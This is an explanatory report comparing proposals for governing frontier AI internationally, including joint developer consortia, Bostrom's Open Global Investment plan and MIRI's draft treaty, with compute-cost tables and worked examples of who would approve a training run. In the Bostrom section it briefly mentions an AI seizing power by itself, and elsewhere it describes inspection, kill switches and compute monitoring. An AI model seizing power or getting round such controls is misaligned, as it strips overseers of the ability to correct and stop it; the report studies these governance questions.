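The rest of the G7 (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) would therefore have needed more than nine months, and Epoch AI considers training runs longer than that not worthwhile. The figures leave out clusters Epoch AI had not identified and potential members outside the G7, such as South Korea. They are also badly out of date, since Colossus 2 alone now has more capacity than all three rows combined.

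The memo predicted that Europe would catch up partly through five gigafactories by 2027, but the Commission didn't open its tender, for seven, until July 2026. Europe's flagship public supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has 24,000 chips. If they are about as fast as H100s, a frontier training run on JUPITER would take more than three years.

Canada has since pledged 500 megawatts of computing capacity, according to *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Nichols, 2026). An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of cooling and other equipment, so 500 megawatts would power about 357,000 of them, more than four times the G7 figure in the table. But this is a national programme to help smaller Canadian firms get compute, and Canada has not promised the capacity to a joint laboratory.

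Chips in a member country may also belong to foreign companies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Meta has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, while the Canadian government has committed C$2 billion to compute. Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to rely as little as possible on foreign-owned machines. But they acknowledge that even the partnership's own data centres would run on American chips, so the United States could hold the project back by restricting exports.

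### The price of staying at the frontier

The memo's cost projections start from the estimated $480 million cost of training Grok 4 and the $3 billion of hardware used for its predecessor, Grok 3. They apply past growth rates to these figures, 2.4-fold a year for training runs and 1.9-fold a year for clusters.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
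| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The memo's projection for training runs has held up fairly well. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion, and Nesov's estimate of 1.3×10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026 implies about $1.8 billion. The memo's projection for clusters was far too low. At the prices the Centre for Future Generations used in 2025, the capacity of Colossus 2 would cost about €25 billion, more than the memo expected a cluster to cost in 2028.

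A single training run would also be a small part of the total cost. If the partnership, like OpenAI in 2024, spent only a tenth of its research compute on final training runs, a $1.4 billion run would imply a research compute budget of about $14 billion. Costs would also keep growing. The memo's growth rate implies a training run of about $38 billion in 2030, whereas MacAskill's plan from January 2026 expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Several rich countries could plausibly share the cost of one frontier model, but it is much less certain that they would keep paying for its successors.

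The partner countries might find it easier to recruit researchers. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues think many of them would "call home" for good pay, enough compute and a project they believed in. But the figure includes people who left long ago, so a French scientist who has spent 20 years in California counts as a potential recruit. The members would also share the cost of data that experts label by hand, which companies rarely publish.

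### What the founders would still have to decide

The memo sketches an organisation with a few core sites rather than one in each member state, so that enough good researchers work in one place. Other computing centres could contribute remotely. The memo cites a French–British collaboration on federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and machines and shares only the results. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff. Governments would supervise the project, and appointed leaders would run it with enough autonomy to act quickly.

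Three months earlier, *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a more commercial version. The paper was written for the Public AI Network, which campaigns for publicly accountable AI. Its model is Airbus, the aircraft manufacturer that France and Germany founded to compete with Boeing and that Britain and Spain later joined. Each country would choose an organisation to take part in a joint "Public AI Company".

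| Question | Abecassis and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | States, as founders or in looser roles such as research partner | National organisations, such as Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada or a public laboratory |
| What do members share? | Funding, compute, staff, data and research | Compute, expertise, the costly first stage of training, and one product strategy |
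| Who runs it? | Appointed leaders under government oversight | Managers who make commercial decisions based on customers' needs |
| How do members vote? | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who selects projects and divides the compute? | Not specified | Not specified, but no permanent national quotas |
| Who gets the finished models? | The founders choose between licensing, a central service and open release | Each national organisation adapts, owns and runs its own version |

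Both plans are meant to allow fast decisions, but they leave open who would make the most contentious ones. Suppose Japan wanted a model for controlling robots, Germany wanted one for its chemical industry, and there was enough compute for only one large run. Under the memo, the appointed leaders would probably choose, but it doesn't prevent the founders from keeping that decision for themselves. If Germany had contributed in kind, with a data centre that it still operated, it could in practice refuse to run the Japanese project whatever the leaders had decided.

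Tan and colleagues reject permanent quotas because they expect member governments to favour their own companies. Airbus itself did divide the work by country, with Britain making wings and Spain making tail sections. They would begin with about four laboratories and plan from the outset for an orderly shutdown if the company failed. The legal form could be a merger, a cooperative or a looser federation.

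They also doubt that a laboratory modelled on CERN could compete, because it would have the wrong incentives for making products and little access to capital. The memo adapts the table where they make this judgement, but omits the row on research consortia and adds one that rates a multinational partnership highly.

The two plans differ most on what to build first. Tan and colleagues consider a $2 billion frontier model the wrong starting point and would begin by building demand for existing open models. Their first product would take ten people three months and about 100,000 GPU-hours, at a cost of around $150,000. If the GPUs were H100s, this would be about one seven-thousandth of the compute for a frontier run. Building the product would be a cheap way to test whether the laboratories can work together, but it would provide little evidence about whether they could reach the frontier.

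### Behind the leaders, and in the race

The partnership might spend tens of billions without catching up, and still push the leading companies to move faster. Abecassis and colleagues reply that more compute may not keep producing better AI. If the next advances in reasoning require new methods, a smaller laboratory could discover them first. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. The partnership would therefore fund many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs.

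The memo's bet that new methods can make up for a shortage of compute is reasonable, but a successful method might not stay exclusive for long. An American company that learned of it could apply it with many more chips. Leicht says in *The Moonshot* that he was among the critics who questioned whether middle powers need their own frontier AI. He now sees mounting evidence for the worst case, in which the frontier matters a great deal and the United States is unreliable. If so, he argues, countries that want sovereignty must "compete on what we know to work", and anything else is "sovereignty theatre". The memo's approach looks risky by that standard because its methods are unproven.

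Abecassis and colleagues also see an unmet demand for reliable AI. A hospital may prefer a dependable model to a slightly more capable one, and strong courts and data-protection laws could help the partnership win its trust. But those laws would not make the model more reliable, and American companies want the same customers. The partnership also cannot count on national loyalty. According to Tan and colleagues, Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market in France in 2025.

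Governments could create some of the demand themselves. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* recommends binding, reciprocal public procurement. For example, Korean ministries might commit to buying European AI, and European ministries to buying Korean AI.

The argument from bargaining power is the most convincing, because it requires the least technical success. Even a model six months behind the leaders would limit what a foreign supplier could charge or threaten, and strengthen its owners' position in talks about international rules. Europe lacked the technology for this kind of leverage in the Intelsat negotiations, and the partnership would be in a similar position as long as it depended on American chips.

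None of this resolves the worry that a partnership would intensify the race to AGI. The memo predicts a "race-to-the-top", in which companies behave more responsibly because they have to compete with the partnership for researchers. But it also promises members stronger armed forces, urges them to act before the opportunity passes, and includes no rule for slowing down. A partnership far behind the leaders would add little competitive pressure, since American companies already have Chinese rivals. If it caught up, though, it would shrink the lead that a cautious company could use for a pause. Its members would then need an agreement with the United States and China. The memo expresses hope for such an agreement but does not set out how it would work.

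### Government commitments in 2026

No group of governments has adopted either plan, but Canada and Germany have taken some steps in that direction. In February 2026 they signed a joint declaration on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mentions possible cooperation with LawZero, Bengio's AI safety laboratory in Montreal.

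In September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two governments would give it up to C$300 million to develop a new form of AI that is both capable and safe. This is close to the memo's idea of betting on different methods. But the funding is at most roughly US$215 million, less than half the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Joint funding alone also doesn't make LawZero an international project in Forethought's sense, which requires several governments to oversee the work.

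Canada joined Europe's shared supercomputing programme in October. EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026) says that this gives Canada access to the programme's computers, including JUPITER. Membership makes more machines available to Canadian researchers and companies but does not create a joint developer. Even together, Europe and Canada cannot match the giant American data centres, according to Loupia's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, visited Berlin in early November, but this produced no new funding terms or deadlines, according to EconoTimes' *Solomon's Berlin Meetings Put Canada-Germany AI Cooperation in Focus* (2026).

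The European Future AI Initiative, launched in December, is closer to a joint developer, though far too small to compete at the frontier.

The Canadian government will invest up to C$1.6 billion in the Canadian AI developer Cohere, alongside private investors including Nvidia, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). That is more than five times what Canada and Germany together promised LawZero. Abecassis and colleagues consider such support for national champions too fragmented to reach the frontier. Tan and colleagues name Cohere as an organisation Canada could choose to take part in their proposed joint company.

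## The case against building a joint developer

The designs so far would have governments sponsor a joint developer of advanced AI. Two groups of critics oppose this but agree on little else. One wants companies to keep building AGI while investors worldwide buy shares in them. The other wants governments to limit and inspect AI development without doing any of it themselves.

### Companies with shareholders around the world

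In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out a detailed plan for leaving AGI development to one or more companies, in which people, pension funds and governments from any country could invest. The host government, most likely the United States, would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. Boards would supervise managers more closely than usual. Bostrom regards the present situation as an imperfect version of this model. He isn't strongly committed to the model, but wants people to compare it with the alternatives.

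A company's managers would choose which models to build and how to divide its chips among them, and they would answer to a board and shareholders. The host government could forbid certain lines of development, block a release, or stop work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. Bostrom calls this a dual veto. A project would need the support of both the company and the government, while a state-run project would need only the government's.

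Bostrom leaves open whether one company or several should develop AGI. If there were several, a company that refused to build something harmful might lose the business to a competitor. If there were only one, the American government might restrict rivals' access to advanced chips, or license only the chosen company to develop AGI. The government would then decide who could develop the most advanced AI, much as in Belfield's partnership.

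Other governments would have less direct influence. They could buy shares, regulate products sold in their own countries and put diplomatic pressure on Washington. As a last resort, they could seize any of the company's data centres on their territory.

Owning shares might not give foreign investors much control either. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class. The other two might be restricted to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and the third might go to founders and other key parties. If 90% of the shares had one vote, 9% had ten and 1% had a thousand, the owners of that 1% would hold 85% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but under this kind of structure a few people could control a company with millions of foreign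 shareholders.

Investors would also want assurance that the United States wouldn't take over the company once it became extremely valuable. Bostrom suggests public pledges, treaties, overseas holding companies and data centres in several countries. He also describes a shared kill switch with a voting rule, which MacAskill's plan lacks. Each participating country would regularly send the data centres a signed message, and the chips would work only while enough messages arrived. If the chips needed messages from at least four of nine countries, any six countries could shut the data centres down by withholding theirs, but five could not.

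### Speed and property rights

Bostrom's main practical argument is that the companies already exist. If AGI is only a few years away, governments may not have time to negotiate a treaty, recruit researchers and build data centres. Private investors could pay for much of the work, and company leaders would resist his plan less than one that replaced them. He compares it with three alternatives:

- A secret American project like the Manhattan Project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership and give rival countries a stronger reason to race.
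- A laboratory like CERN would need large public budgets and would struggle to keep secrets with staff from many countries. It would also have no monopoly unless governments separately agreed to ban competing projects.
- A joint venture like Intelsat comes closest to his own model. However, it would shut out private investors, whose financial interest might lead them to oppose a government seizure.

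He concedes that people might consider a project run by governments more legitimate than an American company. Other countries might also get better tax terms from it, since taxes on an American company's profits go mainly to the United States.

Algon's *Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique* (2025) includes a table estimating that Bostrom's model would take months to set up and each of the three alternatives would take years. Some of the table's entries are the summary's own judgements, and the contrast is probably too sharp. A joint body that needs no new treaty can start within a year, as EuroHPC did. Bostrom's plan is quick mainly where it resembles what companies already do. The protections that would set it apart from the status quo, such as a binding promise not to nationalise, would ideally be backed by new laws and treaties too.

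Bostrom also thinks American property law would protect foreign partners better than a treaty. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would continue to cooperate fully on atomic energy afterward, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, but the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners, including foreign ones, for property it takes.

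This is a good argument for investors who want a return and a weaker one for governments that want influence. Bostrom notes that the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million in 1980 for land that the United States had seized in breach of a treaty. The tribe has refused the money because it wants the land. A government that bought shares to gain a say over AGI might likewise receive a fair price and lose its say. Bostrom also acknowledges that the United States has frozen or seized foreign assets during security crises.

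Bostrom also argues that his model would spread the gains more evenly than an American state project. On the Gini index, 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. That comparison doesn't count against an international consortium, which could reserve part of its profits for poorer countries, as MacAskill's plan does.

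### Shareholders and existential risk

A reader who responded online to Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argued that corporate law exists to regulate economic competition and is unsuited to a technology that could decide humanity's future. Everyone would bear the risk, but directors would answer to people rich enough to own shares and would face pressure to release systems quickly even when caution would be better for the world. The reader also doubted that the arrangement would be temporary, as Bostrom intends, because the most valuable company in history could easily block any reform that threatened its owners.

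In his paper and his answers to similar criticisms, Bostrom replies that American law already lets directors consider more than immediate profit, and that a company could register as a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to pursue a wider mission. He argues that shareholders would care about more than dividends because they would also live in the world that AGI created. He points out that officials and heads of charities misuse their positions too, and that critics need a reason to think companies are worse. He adds that governments could still regulate or tax the company heavily.

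Bostrom's best reply is the dual veto, but it helps only if the company and the government have different interests. A government that owned shares, taxed the company's profits and relied on its models for defence would have strong reasons to let a risky project continue. Bostrom also expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI improves very quickly, and suggests putting government representatives inside the company. Officials would then learn about dangers sooner, but they might also come to share the company's priorities.

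Another objection is that the plan would financially reward founders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Wei Dai, who makes this objection, says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was valued at $1 billion. Bostrom replies that the founders and investors followed the rules of the existing economy and that governments shouldn't confiscate their gains retroactively, though he would accept higher taxes on extreme wealth.

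Bostrom doesn't claim that his model would stop an AI from seizing power by itself, and says that every governance model has this problem. A member of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, disagreed, arguing that governments could prevent such an AI from being built at all. Bostrom accepts that anyone who wants to stop AGI should choose a different model. He thinks researchers are more likely to make AI safe than governments are to halt it.

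### An inspectorate before a laboratory

Many people who want to halt AI development, or at least strictly limit it, also oppose a joint laboratory. In 2026 a drafter of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for binding international limits, argued that a "CERN for AI" is a distraction. On this view, the world mainly lacks enforcement and political will, which more research would not provide.

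The argument against a joint laboratory is that each of three possible versions has a serious flaw. Merging the leading companies into one project while everyone paused would make AI safer, but their chief executives would never agree to it. A centre for safety research could probably get funding, but it would have no power to make a company stop. Governments are most likely to pay for a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the leaders, but it would remain two or three generations behind unless the leaders paused.

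The drafter gives no calculation for that last claim, and whether it is true depends on the budget. If the European Future AI Initiative's chips are H100s, a full year of its planned compute would equal about a seventh of a frontier training run. At the recent rate of growth, frontier runs were that size about 15 months ago. The initiative will also need most of its compute for other work.

This criticism is fair to the projects governments have funded, but not to every project they could fund, such as the Centre for Future Generations' €25 billion plan. If that plan's data centres took two years to build and frontier training runs grew 25-fold in the meantime, to 2.5×10^28 FLOP, all its chips working together for nine months at 40% of peak speed could still manage about 1.4×10^28. The laboratory would be only months behind in compute, though it might lag further in methods and experience.

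Under one proposal, governments would first agree on red lines and then create an inspectorate like the IAEA to check compliance. Leading companies have already promised, at a summit in Seoul, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. The proposal's drafter says that the EU's AI Act, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the nuclear treaties all developed in this order. But the IAEA's statute dates from 1956, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970, so governments might be able to set up an inspectorate before they agree on all the red lines.

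In 2026 Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis both called for a body like the IAEA, and Dario Amodei called for red lines with enforcement. Their support shows that an inspectorate is politically plausible, but not that it should replace a joint laboratory. Hassabis wants both an inspectorate and a laboratory, as did Belfield in an earlier project described in the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*. Under Belfield's plan, only countries that made verifiable commitments to safe practices could have accumulated large amounts of compute, and a joint laboratory would have centralised frontier training.

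An inspectorate also has limits. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage argues that an inspectorate would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. A Lawfare article draws similar warnings from the difficulties nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have had in Iran, Syria and Russia. Inspectors can report that a country has hidden a data centre, but other governments still have to act on the report.

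### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) describes in detail what such an inspectorate might do. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, possibly for decades. Companies could keep running their existing models.

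The draft's rules depend on the size of a training run. The last column below, which this report adds, shows what the compute for each size would cost at $2 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed.

| Training | Rule | Cost of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed | Up to $14,000 |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
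| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exemptions | More than $1.4 million |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | More than $140,000 |

MIRI's draft sets the same main compute limit as MAGIC but gives no laboratory a standing right to exceed it. It therefore avoids the objection that nobody, including a consortium, knows how to build AGI safely. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because no one can predict, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. They call their numbers best guesses that need further study.

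Counting FLOP is useful only if inspectors know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would have to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and place it in a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that it could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week under favourable conditions, but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore break the approval rule quite easily, but would struggle to exceed the ceiling.

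The chips would remain privately owned. SpaceXAI could keep Colossus 2 where it is and use it to run existing models under supervision. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared calculations to check that the owner had reported them honestly. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training needs faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

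These checks mainly detect training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models probably couldn't contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors didn't need to monitor their use closely. Today's models are far more capable. The draft accepts that once models can do a substantial part of AI research, governments must control their use as well as their training, and it acknowledges that this would be harder and more invasive.

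### Who would approve a training run

Suppose a university in Lisbon wanted to train a small language model with 2 billion weights on 4 trillion word fragments. The run would take about 5×10^22 FLOP and cost around $70,000. Portugal would first have to report it to the coalition's technical body, which could examine all the code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would then check that the university was using only methods on an approved list. Both would have to give written permission, and either could refuse or demand changes. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it found worrying abilities.

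The article on training sets no deadline for the inspectors and doesn't require them to explain a refusal. Portugal could raise a dispute, but according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the arbitrator might be the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful countries might join the council. However, the article on training names only American and Chinese inspectors, so a new member would gain a veto over policy but not over individual training runs.

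The United States and China could each block the other's projects, which would give them a reason to trade approvals. A country like Portugal would have nothing comparable to offer. If relations between the United States and China broke down, either could stop nearly all medium-sized training in the coalition. Scher and colleagues would probably prefer this to a system in which training could continue despite disagreement, because they want to prevent dangerous progress, but it would give each country a lot of power over projects that cost no more than a car.

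The agreement creates no shared laboratory, so members don't have to choose between, for example, building a model for robots and building one for chemistry. Chip owners decide how to allocate their compute, within the agreement's limits. But someone still has to authorise training, and they could use that power to steer research. The technical body decides which methods are on the approved list. Its director-general can exempt activities considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, subject to the council's veto. Exempt projects could get easier approval or even exceed 10^24 FLOP. An official who exempted medical models but not language models would greatly influence what people built, even though the official ran no projects.

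These decisions would also have to keep up with technical progress. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given level of ability has been falling threefold a year, and it restricts research that would continue this trend. A December 2025 analysis by MIRI suggests that developers catching up with known abilities might cut the compute they need by as much as 60-fold a year. At that rate, abilities that required 10^24 FLOP at the start of a year would require less than 2×10^22 by the end, barely above the level at which runs need approval. The director-general could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If the research restrictions failed, inspectors would have to regulate smaller and smaller projects.

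MIRI's plan doesn't permanently rule out a joint developer either. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for ending the halt, including years of proven success in safety research, strong controls on misuse, and "a globally-monitored AI development project". They leave the project's rules open, so the governments would have to settle what the MAGIC proposal left out, including who would run the project and who could order it to stop.

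## Who would decide which projects run

The designs differ sharply on who could approve, refuse or stop a project, and most are incomplete on this point. In the table, "inferred" marks an entry that is not stated in a design but follows from its other rules.

| Design | Outside runs | The consortium's own projects | Division of compute | Finished models | Halting a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
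| MAGIC | Illegal above 10^24 FLOP; body for exceptions not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Vetting before release; body not specified | Work stops without proof of safety; body not specified |
| Centre for Future Generations blueprint | No authority | Five directors, on a panel's advice; the executive director can overrule the others | The same directors, with at least 25% for foundational research | Governments, by weighted supermajority for major releases | Not specified; executive director (inferred) |
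| MacAskill's draft treaty | Simple majority of votes, so the US alone (inferred) | Two thirds of votes to choose the contractor, with a US veto; projects not specified | Not specified | Two thirds of votes, with a US veto | Not specified; kill switches appear only in the summary |
| Belfield's partnership | No authority; national regulators decide | Probably the US government, after consulting members | US government (inferred) | US government (inferred) | US government (inferred) |
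| Bridge-power partnership | No authority | Not specified; appointed leaders (inferred) | Not specified | Founders; voting rule not specified | Not specified |
| Open Global Investment | Host government, under national law | Company managers; host government has a veto | Company managers | Company; host government has a veto | Company or host government |
| MIRI's draft agreement | US and Chinese inspectors, each with a veto; above 10^24 FLOP, only with an exemption | No joint projects | Owners of the chips | Owners of the chips, within limits (inferred) | Technical body; the US and China can each veto its decisions |

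The last two rows have the fewest gaps because neither design creates a joint developer. Companies already have managers who choose projects and divide up chips, so Bostrom and MIRI only had to add outside controls. The founders of a new laboratory would have to decide how to do both, and none of the five designs with such a laboratory has a complete rule for stopping a run under way.

In their companion paper to the original MAGIC proposal, Miotti and Wasil are slightly more specific about who would decide. They expect innovation to proceed once "world leaders and AI experts" have judged it safe and beneficial, but do not specify who would belong to either group or what would happen if the groups disagreed.

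### A request from São Paulo

Suppose a university group in São Paulo wants to train a biology model with 3×10^27 FLOP to predict which genetic mutations cause disease. Brazil is not a founding member of any of the bodies below. At 40% of peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, the run would take 2.1 billion H100-hours, cost $4.2 billion, and occupy all of Colossus 2 for about 58 days. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that frontier runs will become too expensive for any academic group, so suppose the Brazilian government has promised to pay. The group would still need someone to provide the computers and, under some designs, permission to do the run.

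**MAGIC.** If Brazil had signed the treaty, the run would exceed the legal compute limit by a factor of 3,000. Hausenloy and colleagues propose no office to receive applications. A cloud provider would presumably refuse the group, because Brazilian law would require it to block the run. The refusal would be based only on the run's size, since the limit applies regardless of a model's purpose, and the paper proposes no way to appeal.

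The group's best chance would presumably be to persuade MAGIC to build the model itself, because the consortium is supposed to start with specialised scientific systems. The group's researchers could also apply to work there. MAGIC would screen applicants for conflicts of interest and security risks, select them for expertise, and try to represent many countries. But anyone it hired would have to accept a non-compete clause and could not take the work back to São Paulo. If Brazil had stayed out of the treaty, the ban would not bind the group, but member states would refuse to sell Brazil the chips.

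**The Centre for Future Generations blueprint.** This laboratory could not forbid the run, so the group would go to it only for compute. Petropoulos and colleagues would let universities from non-member countries take part in specific programmes under strict security rules, but they do not specify whether such a university could lead one. The Director of Research would presumably receive the proposal and could reject it for not fitting the mission, having too little promise, or duplicating work that companies would do anyway. The last reason is plausible, since companies already build biology models.

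Even if a proposal were approved, the people who wrote it might be excluded from the work. The blueprint uses synthetic biology as its example of an ability that could require stronger security, so the directors would probably place the programme in the upper tier, where in-house teams work with very little outside help. The run would also use about a sixth of the laboratory's compute for a year, so it would probably count as a major scaling decision, which would need a weighted supermajority of governments.

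The blueprint has no appeals procedure, but the group could seek compute elsewhere. It might rent the laboratory's spare chips, though the plan mentions only private customers. Brazil could also apply to join. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that one existing member act as "champion" for each applicant country and handle the early talks before all the members vote.

Under MacAskill's draft treaty in Forethought's paper, the group would need the organisation's approval because the run is three times the 10^27 FLOP threshold. The application would presumably go to the board of governors, where only countries with more than 1% of the investment have seats. The treaty's one condition for approval is that overseers can verify that the model is not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. A model trained on DNA should meet that condition more easily than one trained on computer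 code.

The obvious worry is that this model might help someone design a pathogen, which the condition does not cover. The treaty's preamble defines a safe model as one that cannot help anyone develop new biological weapons, but that definition applies only to the organisation's own models. The board could presumably apply it here too, or refuse for some other reason, because the draft doesn't limit the grounds for refusal. If approval needs only a simple majority, the American vote would decide the outcome. There is no court or tribunal to hear a complaint. If the group went ahead without approval, Brazil could lose its good standing and with it all AI-related trade.

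Even with approval, the group would have to rent its chips in a member country unless Brazil joined, because only members could buy them.

Bostrom's Open Global Investment plan has no international body to receive a group's request for compute. The decision would depend on where the group found its chips, which in practice would probably be the United States. If US law required a licence, a regulator could refuse one on safety grounds. If the government had licensed only one company to work at the frontier, it would turn the group away regardless of its model's merits. Otherwise the group would need only a willing supplier, though a supplier might prefer to keep its chips for its own models.

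Only this design, of the four, would probably let the group go to court, since American law usually allows people to challenge a regulator's decision. Bostrom does not promise this; it is inferred from the legal system the plan relies on. A company's refusal to sell would be much harder to contest. The Brazilian government could buy shares and complain at the annual meeting, but would probably have too few votes to change the outcome.

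A refusal would matter most under MAGIC, because the group could not do its run anywhere else. MAGIC and MacAskill's treaty are the two designs that set an international limit on the size of a run, but neither requires anyone to assess the biological risk.

### Building AI and making the rules

Researchers who classify possible international AI institutions usually distinguish a joint developer from a rule-setting body. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight tasks that such institutions might perform and divides them into two groups. The first group, research and spreading the technology, includes developing frontier AI. The second, rulemaking and enforcement, includes setting safety standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as compute. Several of the paper's authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

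"International Institutions for Advanced AI" outlines four institutions. A commission would seek scientific agreement on the risks, and a safety project would do technical research. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would develop or buy advanced models and make them available to countries that could not build their own. An "Advanced AI Governance Organization" would set standards and perhaps inspect data centres.

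The collaborative would have to give many countries useful technology without also spreading dangerous abilities. The governance organisation would have to persuade states to accept its rules, and revise those rules quickly enough. An official who was good at one job might be poor at the other, because the collaborative would aim to satisfy users and the governance organisation would sometimes have to disappoint them.

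Ho and colleagues also considered merging some of the four bodies. They paired the commission with the safety project, and the safety project with the collaborative, but not the collaborative with the rule-setter. This is limited support for keeping those two separate, because they did not argue that merging them would create a conflict of interest or claim that their own grouping was the best one. They also saw a useful link between the two, since access to the collaborative's models could reward countries that accepted the rules.

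Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos made a similar division in a broader survey, *International AI Institutions*, published by the Institute for Law & AI in 2023. They sorted 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, one of which enforces restrictions and another of which conducts joint research. They noted that a few proposals, including MAGIC and an earlier idea by the researcher Daniel Dewey, combine these two to create a monopoly. Dewey's precedent was the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international authority a monopoly over nuclear activities. The plan was never adopted, and Dewey conceded that his own version might be politically impossible.

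The IAEA both promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, and the Institute for Law & AI review leaves open whether a body governing AI should have a similar dual mandate. But the IAEA does not build reactors or compete with the organisations it inspects, so it is a poor precedent for a consortium that would train frontier models and also decide who else could train them.

### When a developer judges its rivals

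Under MacAskill's treaty, the organisation would sell access to its models and pay members a share of the profit in proportion to their investment, which would give members a conflict of interest when judging competitors. Suppose a German company applied to train a competing model that would reduce the organisation's profit by $10 billion a year. Approving it would cost the United States $5.2 billion a year. If the applicant were American, the government would recover some of that loss in taxes. Members could therefore be too easily persuaded that a foreign competitor was dangerous, even if they honestly believed they were judging safety.

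The organisation could also disadvantage a rival without refusing it approval. It could lower the threshold so that the rival's next model needed approval, or take months to decide while the organisation's own training continued. It would learn about the rival's methods too, because approval requires oversight of the run. If the contracted company's engineers oversaw the run, they would be reading a rival's plans. The treaty does not specify who the overseers would be.

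Under its 1971 agreement, Intelsat could likewise only make recommendations about rival networks that might cost it money. An AGI organisation with the same commercial interest would have the power to block rival projects.

A consortium would also have to judge the safety of its own runs, and it would be tempted to accept weaker evidence for them. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split the agency in 1974, after years of complaints that it was too lenient with the industry.

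Supporters of a joint project can answer that protecting its lead is the purpose of the scheme. Forethought argues that even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, and the consortium can pause only if nobody is close behind. On this view, refusing a rival project can make everyone safer even if that project is perfectly safe. The argument has merit, but accepting it would make abuse very hard to detect, because outsiders could not distinguish a refusal meant to preserve time for safety work from one meant to preserve revenue. If protecting the consortium's lead is a legitimate ground for refusal, someone with no stake in the consortium should decide when it applies.

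The better argument for combining the roles of developer and regulator is that the people who train the most capable models are likely to know best what a dangerous run looks like. Ho and colleagues make the related point that safety researchers may work best close to where developers build the models. A regulator without frontier models of its own could miss a new danger, or rely on the developer to explain it. But this is a reason to give the regulator access to the developer's models and staff, which doesn't require giving the developer regulatory powers.

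### Proposals that separate the two roles

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* most clearly separates developing AI from overseeing other projects. National regulators would oversee training runs, and an international agency would monitor whether national rules met a common standard. Only countries that complied could import the best chips. A separate American-led partnership would develop AI but have no formal say over anyone else's projects.

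Belfield expects approval of individual runs to develop gradually. At first, companies would have to notify the regulator of a planned run. Later they would submit a risk assessment covering the model's expected abilities, the company's security and its testing plans, perhaps as a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

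The São Paulo group would be better off under this system than under any of the four designs above. The group would apply to a Brazilian regulator, which would have to consider what the model might be able to do. But the separation is weakest in the most important case, because the American regulator would be judging a project led by its own government, and the international agency would have to be willing to criticise the country that supplies most of the technology.

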